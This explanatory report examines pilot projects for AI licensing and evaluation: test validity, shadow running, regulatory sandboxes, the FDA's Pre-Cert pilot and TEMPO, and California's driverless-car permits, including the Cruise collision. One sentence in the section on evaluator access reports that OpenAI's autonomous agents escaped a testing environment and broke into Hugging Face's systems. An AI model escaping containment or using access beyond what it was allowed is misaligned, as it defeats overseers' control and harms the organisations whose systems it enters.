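# Pilot Projects for AI Licensing and Evaluation: Testing the Rules in Real Deployments Before Scaling Them

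## What is tested when AI rules are piloted

A pilot is a limited, time-bound trial of an AI rule, licence or evaluation method, which a government runs to decide whether and how to apply it widely. Most such pilots concern licensing, third-party evaluation, or both. A licence is official permission, with conditions, to do something the law otherwise forbids. In a third-party evaluation, someone other than the AI system's developer or deployer tests or audits it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital or a bank.

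Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants have long needed official approval, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the three US agencies that grant it as models for AI. An AI licence may cover a product, a company or an evaluator. An evaluator's licence is state approval for a private body, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), to check AI systems or developers against set standards. Proposals differ on what a licence would require. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a framework from two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, that made a licence depend on risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, and let the regulator audit applicants.

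Outside testers have fewer conflicts of interest than a company that tests itself, and they may notice different things. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult". This is the main reason to try a rule on a few deployments first. A regulator who writes a licensing rule has to guess which failures matter, which test will reveal them and how long testing will take, and some guesses will be wrong.

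### The product, the test and the procedure

Suppose a regulator plans to require a licence for any chatbot that advises people on housing benefit. To get one, the chatbot must answer 90 per cent of 200 test questions correctly, as marked by an outside tester. The regulator pilots this rule with one chatbot in one city office for three months. The chatbot scores 94 per cent. It then handles 4,000 conversations, and staff read them all and find no answer that cost a claimant money.

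The chatbot has done well, but the regulator has learned almost nothing about the test. A worse chatbot might also have scored 94, but the pilot didn't include one. Claimants in that office may have asked easy questions, in which case a chatbot that scored 60 would have had the same clean record. To judge the test, the regulator would need several chatbots of differing quality, a count of the harmful errors each one makes, and a second tester to mark the same answers. If the low scorers do no more harm than the high scorers, the test is useless for licensing, however good any one chatbot is.

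A pilot can also test the licensing procedure, including who decides, on what evidence, and with what power to stop the system. Nobody had to stop this chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how quickly the regulator could have done it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes licences that regulators can withdraw at any time, lists four grounds for withdrawal: a serious incident, evidence that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, a system that has changed beyond its approved scope, or a change in the regulator's own thresholds. A pilot could simulate each of these and time the regulator's response. The change of scope needs the most rehearsal, because developers update their systems constantly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the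 conditions under which it holds. If the developer replaces the chatbot's underlying model in week six, someone has to decide whether the score of 94 is still valid.

### What a trial can measure about the test

An evaluation tool is an instrument for judging a system or a company, such as a test suite, a questionnaire, a reporting metric or a review procedure. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, includes an interview protocol, a rubric for scoring how mature a developer's process is, and a report template. A trial can examine any such tool's validity, reliability and cost, the burden it creates, and the access to data it needs.

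For a regulator, a test is valid if its score predicts harm in use. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for exams, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies their distinctions to AI. A test has content validity if it covers everything it claims to measure, rather than only the parts that are easy to measure. It has predictive validity if its score forecasts performance in real deployment. A housing test with no questions about eviction lacks content validity, and it will probably lack predictive validity too.

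A second borrowing from exam theory helps to locate the fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out validation as a chain of four inferences, which in the housing case would run as follows:

1. From an answer to a mark. Did the tester mark it correctly?
2. From these 200 questions to all similar questions. Would another 200 give about the same score?
3. From test questions to real claimants, who leave out facts and misstate their income.
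4. From the score to the decision. Is 90 per cent the right place for the line?

Repeating the test in an office can check the first two steps. The third needs data from real use, and the fourth needs a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which no trial can supply. Marking schemes can also fail when markers pass a chatbot's wrong answers because they are long and polite. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity.

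Reliability is the narrower question of whether two testers who examine the same system reach the same result. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluation design, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes a test in which an automated judge scored treatment plans for nineteen invented rheumatology patients twice. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the two sets of scores agreed at 0.83 for one measure and 0.77 for the other. Those figures are respectable, but they show only how consistent one judge was with itself. The paper leaves the comparison with independent experts to a later stage, and treats the link between the scores and harm to patients as a separate question.

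Cost and burden are easier to count, and a pilot that doesn't count them wastes an opportunity. Cost is what the tester and the regulator spend on staff and computing. Burden is the work the developer and deployer have to do, such as filling in forms, finding documents and freeing engineers for interviews. One can be low when the other is high. For example, a questionnaire is cheap for the regulator to send but may take a small company a long time to answer.

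Testers and companies disagree most about access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who sees their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. The terms can be very narrow, as they were after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

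How much access a tester needs depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how far they could see into the target model, how many queries they could make, and how much computing capacity they had. They then looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. For estimating bias between two groups, queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the model's internals. For detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another one, access was decisive. For detecting lies by large language models, going from no access to the internal layers to some access was crucial. A regulator refused access to a model's internals could therefore sometimes ask for more queries instead, but not if it suspects the developer of swapping answers. These trade-offs may not hold for other models, because the first two experiments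 used small classifiers that the researchers had trained for the purpose.

### From the laboratory to live use

A trial can take place at several distances from the public. The table follows the housing chatbot through them.

| Stage | What happens | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | The tester puts a fixed set of questions to the chatbot | Whether claimants ask such questions |
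| Simulation | Actors or software play claimants with invented cases | Whether the invented cases resemble real ones |
| Shadow running | The chatbot drafts answers to real questions; claimants and caseworkers never see them | How people act on the answers |
| Supervised live use | A caseworker approves or corrects each answer before it goes out | How the chatbot does without the caseworker |
| Unsupervised live use | The chatbot answers claimants directly; staff handle complaints and check samples | Rare harms, and harms that nobody reports |

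Engineers often treat these as a series of steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, starts with stored test cases, then moves to simulation, shadow running and a small live deployment. It allows full deployment only after the means to monitor the system and switch back have been tested. Passing one step does not automatically qualify a system for the next. For every transition, *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calls for acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named people responsible and a plan for reversal.

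A model can perform much worse in shadow running than it did in the laboratory. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, reports on a model for predicting a kidney obstruction in infants. In development it scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients, with doctors unable to see its predictions, it scored 0.50, so a regulator relying on the development score would have licensed a model that did no better than chance. The researchers traced the fall to differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, and to a new image format. After corrections the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

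Another use of shadow running matters more for testing the exam itself. Because nobody acts on the output, a regulator can run chatbots that failed the exam alongside those that passed and see whether the ones that failed would have made more harmful mistakes. That comparison would be hard to defend in live use. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, finds shadow evaluation useful but not yet standardised, so two regulators who each require a shadow period may get quite different evidence.

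Human involvement makes an AI system's performance harder to measure in live use. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that a warning system that works will look worse over time, because staff act on the warning, the predicted harm does not occur, and the prediction seems mistaken. Supervision is also hard to interpret, since a caseworker who changes nothing may have found nothing wrong or may have stopped reading. Human judgment is not a reliable standard for checking the AI either. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between AI systems and staff extracting quality measures from hospital records. They also describe a middle position between the last two rows of the table, in which the system acts first and staff review afterwards, and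 they reject the idea that every system should end up unsupervised. Whatever the final level of supervision, monitoring continues after release and is called post-market surveillance.

### Relaxing a rule or advising on it

Many live trials take the form of a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises the trial of a product under agreed conditions. Some definitions, including the one in the *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also require the regulator to relax a rule. Genicot and Moraes (2025) show in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* that in practice not all sandboxes do this. Some let a company operate without a licence it would otherwise need. Others offer only advice on how to comply, as in European data protection, where the law permits no exemptions. Utah temporarily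 adjusts or sets aside a named rule for one company and one use, which it calls regulatory mitigation. A no-action letter, in which a regulator states that it will not enforce a particular rule, falls between a waiver and advice.

A regulator that lifts a rule during a trial can observe what happens without it and check whether anyone was worse off. If the regulator only advises companies, it learns where they misread the rule and where the text is unclear, but it gets no evidence about what would happen without the rule. Genicot and Moraes connect the choice between these approaches to the underlying regime. A sandbox can let companies temporarily skip approval they would otherwise need before selling, but where companies mostly assess themselves, there is little prior approval to skip.

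### How results reach the rules

The quickest way to act on a pilot's results is to change the agreement between regulator and participant. The housing regulator might tell the office to send every question about eviction to a caseworker, starting on Monday. The next quickest is guidance, in which the regulator publishes how it interprets the existing rule. Results about an evaluation tool may go into a technical standard, so that other testers use the same questions and marking scheme. The regulator can change the binding rule by issuing a new regulation under powers it already holds. If the pilot shows that the regulator lacks the power to suspend a licence, the likely route is a new statute, which the legislature must pass. The government may also abandon the rule, the test or the whole idea.

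The OECD toolkit says that sandboxes rarely lead immediately to new regulation, and that in practice the changes tend to be to guidance and advice. It also distinguishes a successful test from permission to sell the product. A test succeeds if it runs as planned, but the regulator may still prohibit the product, approve it under the ordinary rules, or approve it subject to changes in the product or the law. The toolkit therefore tells regulators to establish the legal position for each of these outcomes before the test begins.

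### The case for and against piloting

It is better to find a mistake in a pilot, where it affects one office and ends with the agreement, than in a national rule that affects everyone until someone amends it. The OECD makes the same argument for sandboxes on its AI policy site, saying that regulators can identify risks early and refine requirements before applying them at scale. Regulators can also watch the product at work, which they cannot do from application papers.

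However, pilots are slow. Tests can last from about eight weeks to several years, according to the OECD toolkit, and planning alone usually takes a few dedicated staff. Meanwhile, the rest of the market either waits or carries on without the rule. AI sandboxes are also small. *Europe's AI Sandboxes* (2023), a report from ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, put the typical intake in single figures. A few uneventful deployments are weak evidence about rare harms, or about what would happen at other companies and in other places (the problem of external validity).

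Participants may also capture the regulator. They help draft the testing plan, normally in strict confidence, and a regulator who has spent a year with three companies may come to see the rule as those companies do. The OECD toolkit lists distortion of competition among the drawbacks.

Live trials also expose the public to risk. ForHumanity observes that testing a product before it reaches the market is easier because consumers cannot be harmed, but that regulators learn more from real use. It leaves open whether the people affected should have to consent or at least be told. In the housing office, someone would have to decide what to tell a claimant with an eviction notice before the chatbot answers.

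## The FDA's attempt to certify software companies, 2017–2022

A regulator can license a company instead of each product it makes, on the theory that a careful developer will keep producing safe software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, spent five years testing this idea on medical software, including software that uses machine learning. It called the scheme precertification, or Pre-Cert.

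The FDA regulates devices under a 1976 law, written when a device was usually hardware that stayed the same after it went on sale. A company with a new moderate-risk product normally files a 510(k), an application to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists, the company can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category of device. The FDA then sets special controls, which are conditions that every later device in that category must also meet. Significant changes to a product can require another review, which is a poor fit for software that is constantly updated. In a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the FDA's Brendan O'Leary said Pre-Cert aimed to replace "episodic" oversight with more continuous oversight that drew on what the agency could learn about an organisation.

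### The four steps

Under the model that the FDA published in January 2019, a company making an app to help doctors treat depression, for example, would first go through an excellence appraisal. FDA staff would judge the company on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. They would look at twelve elements of its work, from leadership to software maintenance, and ask for evidence that its procedures worked, such as figures on defects and what managers did about them.

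The FDA would then decide, based mainly on risk, whether the app needed any review before sale. A low-risk app from a precertified company could go straight to market. Apps that did need review would get a streamlined one. The appraisal would already have covered the practices a company uses for all its products, such as code testing, so reviewers would look only at what was specific to the app. After release, the company would send the FDA data on users' experience, the app's performance and its effects on health, which the agency would use to check that both the app and the company still deserved its trust.

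This approach depends on the empirical claim that consistent, rigorous processes result in safe and effective software, which the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists as its first premise. If the claim is true, checking the same processes again for every product is a waste of effort. If the link is weak, a company with good processes could get a bad product to patients with less scrutiny than a competitor's good product would face.

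### Nine companies and a paperwork rule

The FDA launched the pilot in July 2017 and chose nine companies that September: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. More than 100 had applied, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, and the FDA sought a mix of large and small companies, biopharma and technology, and high-risk and low-risk products.

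The FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, not for statistical reasons. Under the Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons. From 2019 the FDA also accepted volunteers as test cases. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* noted that the agency had not made clear how many volunteers there were or what kind of companies they were.

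Participants mostly attended meetings and shared data. Under the FDA's engagement plan, each company reviewed its quality measures with the agency and agreed an agenda for a site visit. The FDA then tried to put the measures from different companies on a common scale. It could require only the information that companies already had to provide by law, and it later reported that what they volunteered was hard to harmonise.

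### Testing the new review against the old one

In its test plan, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA planned two ways to test whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together gave an "equivalent basis" to ordinary review for judging a product safe and effective.

The retrospective test used applications the FDA had already decided. Staff would extract the product-specific parts, try to judge the product from those alone, and list what else they needed to know. They would then check whether an appraisal of the company would have supplied the missing information.

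The prospective test applied shadow running to a regulator's procedure. A company with a new product would go through an appraisal and also file an ordinary application, either a De Novo request or a 510(k). FDA staff would build a mock streamlined package from these materials and hide the rest. A separate team would try to reach a decision from the mock package, and could ask to see particular hidden items if it could not decide without them. The FDA would base its official decision on the full application, so no patient would receive a product that had skipped ordinary review.

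The design had weaknesses, though. It measured the new procedure against the FDA's usual judgement, so at best it could show that the new procedure reproduced the old one, including its mistakes. The plan also said the FDA would consider the model confirmed once the framework "remains static over multiple premarket submissions", but a procedure may stop changing only because nobody has yet tried it on a difficult case. A high correlation between excellence in the company and excellence in the product, which the plan said would also support the model, would have been a better test. The final report gives no such correlation. It mentions that the companies' processes varied in maturity, but it doesn't compare the products of companies with more and less mature processes.

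In a mid-year update, the FDA (2019) reported that reviewers in the retrospective test generally thought they could make a decision from the reduced material. However, the appraisal summary they used was a mock-up that the Pre-Cert team had written from site visits and public comments, not an appraisal of the company behind the application. The test therefore provided little evidence about whether real appraisals contain what reviewers need.

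The update also covered the first real appraisals. Each took three to four days, instead of the five the FDA had expected, and needed at least five specialists, in software, clinical matters, premarket review, compliance and business operations. That is at least 15 to 20 staff days per company, not counting preparation or the company's own time. The FDA said these appraisals had "confirmed" that companies could demonstrate the elements in the model. But a few months later Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, told foreign regulators in *U.S. FDA Update* (2019) that firm conclusions would require more appraisals.

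In September 2020, the FDA's update *Developing the Software Precertification Program* reported that the amount and kind of hidden information needed to match an ordinary review varied, and that the agency was still looking for the reasons. This unreliability was a serious problem for a scheme meant to make review more predictable. The last step of the model also had a gap. Companies collected plenty of data on how people used their products and how well the software ran, but the FDA found it harder to identify measures of health benefit. The agency had also not yet tested any threshold for excellence, so the appraisal still had no pass mark.

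By then, Covid restrictions had pushed the FDA towards remote appraisals, for which companies prepared evidence beforehand. The agency considered this a viable alternative to a long site visit, although it later noted that site visits went into considerably more depth.

### What the final report counted

The September 2022 report is vague about the size of the trial, as the table shows.

| Item | Figure |
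|---|---|
| Main participants | 9 |
| Additional test companies | No total given |
| In-person appraisals | "Several" |
| Devices available for testing | "Few" |
| Performance indicators and metrics identified | 250, in nine categories |
| Companies certified | 0 |
| Products authorised through Pre-Cert | 0 |

The FDA deliberately certified no companies and authorised no products through the pilot. In a page of questions and answers, *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the agency told companies that it did not intend to do either while it was still testing the scheme. At least one company, Pear, supplied a real submission, and RAPS reported in 2019 that the Pre-Cert team would apply its new review format to it. But without a count of submissions, or of how often the two procedures agreed, outsiders cannot tell how much evidence supports the FDA's findings.

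Some of those findings are still useful for designing evaluations of AI companies. The FDA learned more from performance data collected over time than from written procedures. It also began its appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The agency concluded that any routine scheme would have to define the appraisal elements in advance and use specially trained teams.

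A smaller lesson from the retrospective test was that reviewers could work with either a one-line statement that the company had passed or a full report on the appraisal, but a mid-length summary raised more questions than it answered. In *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, device regulation specialist Adrienne Lenz (2022) observed that writing the full report could be as burdensome as producing the documents it was supposed to replace.

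The results mostly went against the original idea. The FDA found that appraising the company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It said it needed further work to identify any low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A more modest proposal survived, in which a good appraisal shortens the product review and lets reviewers concentrate on clinical evidence and security. I think the main reason to doubt that company licences can replace product testing is that a well-run company can still build a depression app that doesn't help anyone.

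### The missing power

Doubts about the FDA's authority arose early. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that one medical technology group argued the agency should need approval from Congress before launching the programme. In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, took up the question. Their letter, which Warren's office announced in *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices* (2018), asked how certifying developers would ensure that their products were safe and effective.

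Comstock (2018) counted at least 50 questions in the 12-page letter, including how the FDA would pay for the programme without the usual fees from applicants. The senators also asked which statutes the agency was relying on and whether it would need new powers to certify companies outside a pilot. In a passage quoted by MedTech Dive, they worried that the pilot might shorten or remove premarket review. The FDA replied in June 2019. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2019) published the reply that October and said the senators still doubted the safety of the model and the FDA's authority to run the pilot.

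The FDA tried to solve the legal problem with the De Novo route, which already allowed it to write special controls for a new type of device. In principle, it could make parts of the excellence appraisal into a special control. But special controls apply to every device of a type, and the FDA wanted to experiment on particular companies. If it had approved Pear's product on these terms, competitors with equivalent products would have had to meet conditions designed for the pilot, even if they had not joined it. The FDA had planned to soften this by letting competitors satisfy the controls with other data. In the end, it reported that it could not test the approach on a broad sample of devices or limit the consequences to the companies that had volunteered.

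The FDA concluded in 2022 that the certification model was "not practical to implement" under existing law. MedTech Dive noted that new powers could supplement the established pathways without replacing them.

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had warned the FDA about this for years, told Al-Faruque (2022) that the agency had wasted time and resources on a programme it should have known was not feasible. He blamed the industry for encouraging it. Al-Faruque's article, *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, also raises a problem of fairness that new legislation would not fix. An established company can support an appraisal with years of data, while a start-up has little, however good its product.

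A reasonable reply to Thompson is that the pilot served its purpose. It exposed a power the FDA lacked, and did so before hundreds of companies had reorganised themselves to win certification. The FDA made a version of this argument, saying the pilot had helped show which new statutory authorities could support a future scheme. Steve Silverman, a former head of compliance for devices at the FDA, also defended the concept of precertification. In *Digital Health Precertification*, he blamed the failure on leaving Congress out of the discussions, and wanted the agency to win legislators over while it was still redesigning the scheme.

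The reply is only partly convincing. The FDA had already written in its 2019 test plan that letting low-risk products straight onto the market would take additional legislation, so it did not need three more years to find that out. If the FDA used the pilot to identify a missing power, it should also have been able to describe that power. Lenz pointed out that the final report gave no details of the legal framework the FDA wanted, except that it should be flexible and based on risk. The evidence about appraisals is a better defence of the pilot, because the FDA could not have learned from statutes that reviewers needed varying amounts of hidden information, or that health benefits were hard to measure.

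### What followed

The FDA passed the follow-up work to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership with industry. Congress did not create a precertification route. In July 2026 the FDA's programme page, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, still stated that the new approach "would require a legislative change".

In December 2022, Congress passed a narrower measure that lets the FDA approve a plan for specified future changes when it authorises a device. The company can then make those changes without a new application. Thompson had recommended this kind of change protocol as something the FDA could largely use already. The measure deals with frequent updates one product at a time, without requiring the FDA to judge whether the company is excellent.

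The FDA's next large experiment with digital health, the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, announced in December 2025, also focuses on products. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) explains that TEMPO relies on a power the agency already used, enforcement discretion, or choosing not to enforce a requirement. The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a model in which Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, pays for managing chronic conditions based on results.

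Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a US manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce premarket authorisation requirements for a device used in ACCESS care. The device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. The FDA asks likely participants for safety data, a plan to limit risks, performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a timetable for interim reports. It expects them to apply for ordinary authorisation later, using the data they have collected. It plans to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

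TEMPO keeps Pre-Cert's monitoring of real-world performance but drops its appraisal of the company. The FDA does not intend to ask for detailed documentation of a manufacturer's quality system when choosing participants. Enforcement discretion also avoids the De Novo problem, since an arrangement with one manufacturer sets no conditions for its competitors. The drawback is that patients now use products that have not been through premarket review, which never happened under Pre-Cert. Manufacturers may also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards.

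The FDA (2026) named Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July. Dexcom's glucose programme gives patients and clinicians data and AI insights, and is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) lists three more participants by September, Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind, and reports critics' complaint that participants largely define their own safety boundaries. The FDA's list of requested information partly supports that complaint, because the manufacturer proposes the risk plan and the performance goals, although the agency can refuse a participant whose proposals are too weak. The list doesn't mention a comparison group, and without one it will be difficult to tell whether patients improved because of the device.

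The FDA is considering a different kind of licence for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on assessing the competence of such devices, partly modelled on how doctors qualify. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that a device would go through benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation of its performance. The FDA would examine the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying model. It suggested this approach because a generative system's inputs and outputs are too varied for the usual testing on a representative sample to be practical.

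The paper contains 26 questions for the public, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), and is not guidance. It had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some of the objections are familiar. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers are questioning the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. States have their own powers in this area, as Utah's AI prescribing pilots show.

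## California's permits for driverless cars

The FDA ended Pre-Cert without certifying any company. California has gone further with driverless cars. It has moved companies from supervised tests to paid rides with nobody at the wheel, suspended one company and rewritten its rules. Its experience therefore also covers what happens after regulators grant full permission.

### Two agencies and a ladder of permits

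A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive themselves on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses businesses that carry passengers for hire, decides whether they may carry the public and charge for it. According to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling by a CPUC commissioner, the legislature gave the DMV its role in 2014. The CPUC relies on much older powers over charter carriers, which cover passenger safety, consumer protection and the fitness of the company.

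Both agencies separate testing from "deployment", which means operating outside a testing programme.

| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test car with a safety driver | Testing with a driver | Drivered pilot | No |
| Test car with nobody driving | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot | No |
| Commercial service with a safety driver | Deployment | Drivered deployment | Yes |
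| Commercial service with nobody driving | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Yes |

A company must hold the DMV permit in each row before it can have the CPUC permit beside it, as CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains. The permits also come with limits. Each company names an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, hours and weather in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, and it has to apply again to widen that domain. (Utah's AI prescribing pilots use staged release too, with doctors in the safety driver's role.)

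### From free rides to fares

The CPUC began by allowing only free rides. Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors (GM), and the ride-hailing companies Lyft and Uber had petitioned it to change its rules. Randolph (2018) responded with a draft pilot in *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service*, and on 31 May 2018 the commission authorised two versions, one with a safety driver and one without. In the driverless version, passengers had to be able to reach a remote operator throughout the ride.

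Companies had to file quarterly reports with the CPUC on how their passenger service was running, and driverless operators also had to file a plan for protecting passengers. When the commission later designed its deployment permits, it asked for data on pick-up and drop-off locations, miles travelled and wheelchair-accessible rides. According to a CPUC resolution on the permit for Waymo, a sister company of Google, the commission would use such data to monitor progress on goals such as cutting air pollution, particularly in disadvantaged communities. The data are useful for transport policy but of little use for judging how well the cars drive, which the CPUC largely left to the DMV.

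In November 2020 the commission created the deployment programmes, which allow fares and shared rides (CPUC, 2020). It also promised a later proceeding to evaluate the companies' data and revise the rules. That proceeding opened in August 2025 (CPUC, 2025), more than three years after the commission began issuing commercial permits.

The first companies climbed the ladder quickly:

- September 2021: the DMV issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo, as California DMV (2021) reported.
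- February 2022: the CPUC gave both companies permission to charge for rides with a safety driver. CPUC (2022) said that a carrier whose pilot permit was in good standing could ask to convert it.
- June 2022: Cruise received the first permit for paid driverless rides. The CPUC limited it to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog.
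- August 2023: the CPUC let both companies charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

Cruise's June 2022 permit looks like a well-designed pilot, with a small fleet, quiet hours and low speeds. By August 2023, the company was running about 300 cars at night and 100 by day.

San Francisco's transport agencies and fire department opposed the August approvals. Driverless cars had stopped in traffic, blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes, and the fire department had logged more than 50 such incidents that year. The transport agencies wanted the CPUC to expand service in smaller steps and collect data on unplanned stops first. The commissioners approved both companies three to one. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted with the majority, acknowledged that the commissioners did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

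A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed. Waymo's approval later survived a legal challenge, Baker notes, but Cruise lost its permission within eleven weeks.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, a routine manoeuvre to clear the road. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

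Cruise met the DMV the next day, and the two gave different accounts of the meeting. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had then moved again. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to several agencies, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. Staff who knew about the dragging had not described it aloud. The firm blamed poor judgement and hostility towards regulators, and found no proof of a plan to deceive them.

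On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect returned it to the first permit stage. The CPUC also suspended all three of Cruise's passenger permits, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*.

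In 2024, Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500 for withholding information, and paid the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, $1.5 million because its first written crash reports left out the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a very small sum compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the business. Losing the permits was a far heavier sanction. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

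### What the earlier stages had left untested

By October 2023, Cruise had shown that its cars could complete ordinary trips in San Francisco. For the public, the critical flaw in the permit involved a situation that ordinary trips almost never produce, in which a car has already hit someone and must either move or stay put. This would not have come up in any pilot of reasonable size. A tester could have staged it with a dummy or in simulation, along with other crashes, to check that the software keeps the car still when it cannot identify what is underneath.

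The pilots had not tested Cruise's candour either. The DMV depended on the company for both the recording and an account of what it showed. During the free-ride stage, the agency could have picked a few minor incidents at random, asked for the raw recordings, timed the response, and compared each recording with the company's written account.

The DMV's deployment rules refer to a data recorder that stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. This safeguard has a gap because the recorder need not capture what the car does after the collision, which was the part that mattered in the Cruise case. The definition is still in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8*, the version of the rules the agency adopted in 2026.

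No one had rehearsed a suspension either. The DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video.

### Counting takeovers

Throughout this period, the best-known measure of driverless technology in California was the disengagement report. Companies with testing permits had to tell the DMV each year how many miles their cars had driven themselves and how often the automation had switched off. techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* quotes the definition of a disengagement, which covered failures of the technology and cases where safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Journalists and companies divided the miles by the disengagements, and a higher result looked better.

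Claims Journal (2020) reported that Zoox had one disengagement about every 1,700 miles in 2019, while Apple had one every 118, which made Zoox look 14 times better. Apple looked more than 100 times better than it had a year earlier, when it recorded about one disengagement per mile. But it had also cut its testing sharply, so the improvement may have come from better software, easier routes or a change in what Apple counted.

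Suppose two companies use identical software and each drive 100,000 miles. The first tells its test drivers to take over at all roadworks, and records 100 disengagements. The second tells them to wait until the car is about to make a mistake, and records 10. The second company therefore reports 10,000 miles per disengagement and the first only 1,000, even though the second company's drivers took more risks with other people's safety. The second company could improve its figure further by testing on empty roads, or by leaving out disengagements where it later decides the car would have coped alone.

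The report was unreliable by the standards for evaluation tools, because two companies could count the same event differently. Its validity was also doubtful, since a takeover might mean that the software was bad or that the driver was careful. The DMV's own accounts of what counted don't quite match. The quoted definition covers only failures and safety-related takeovers, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

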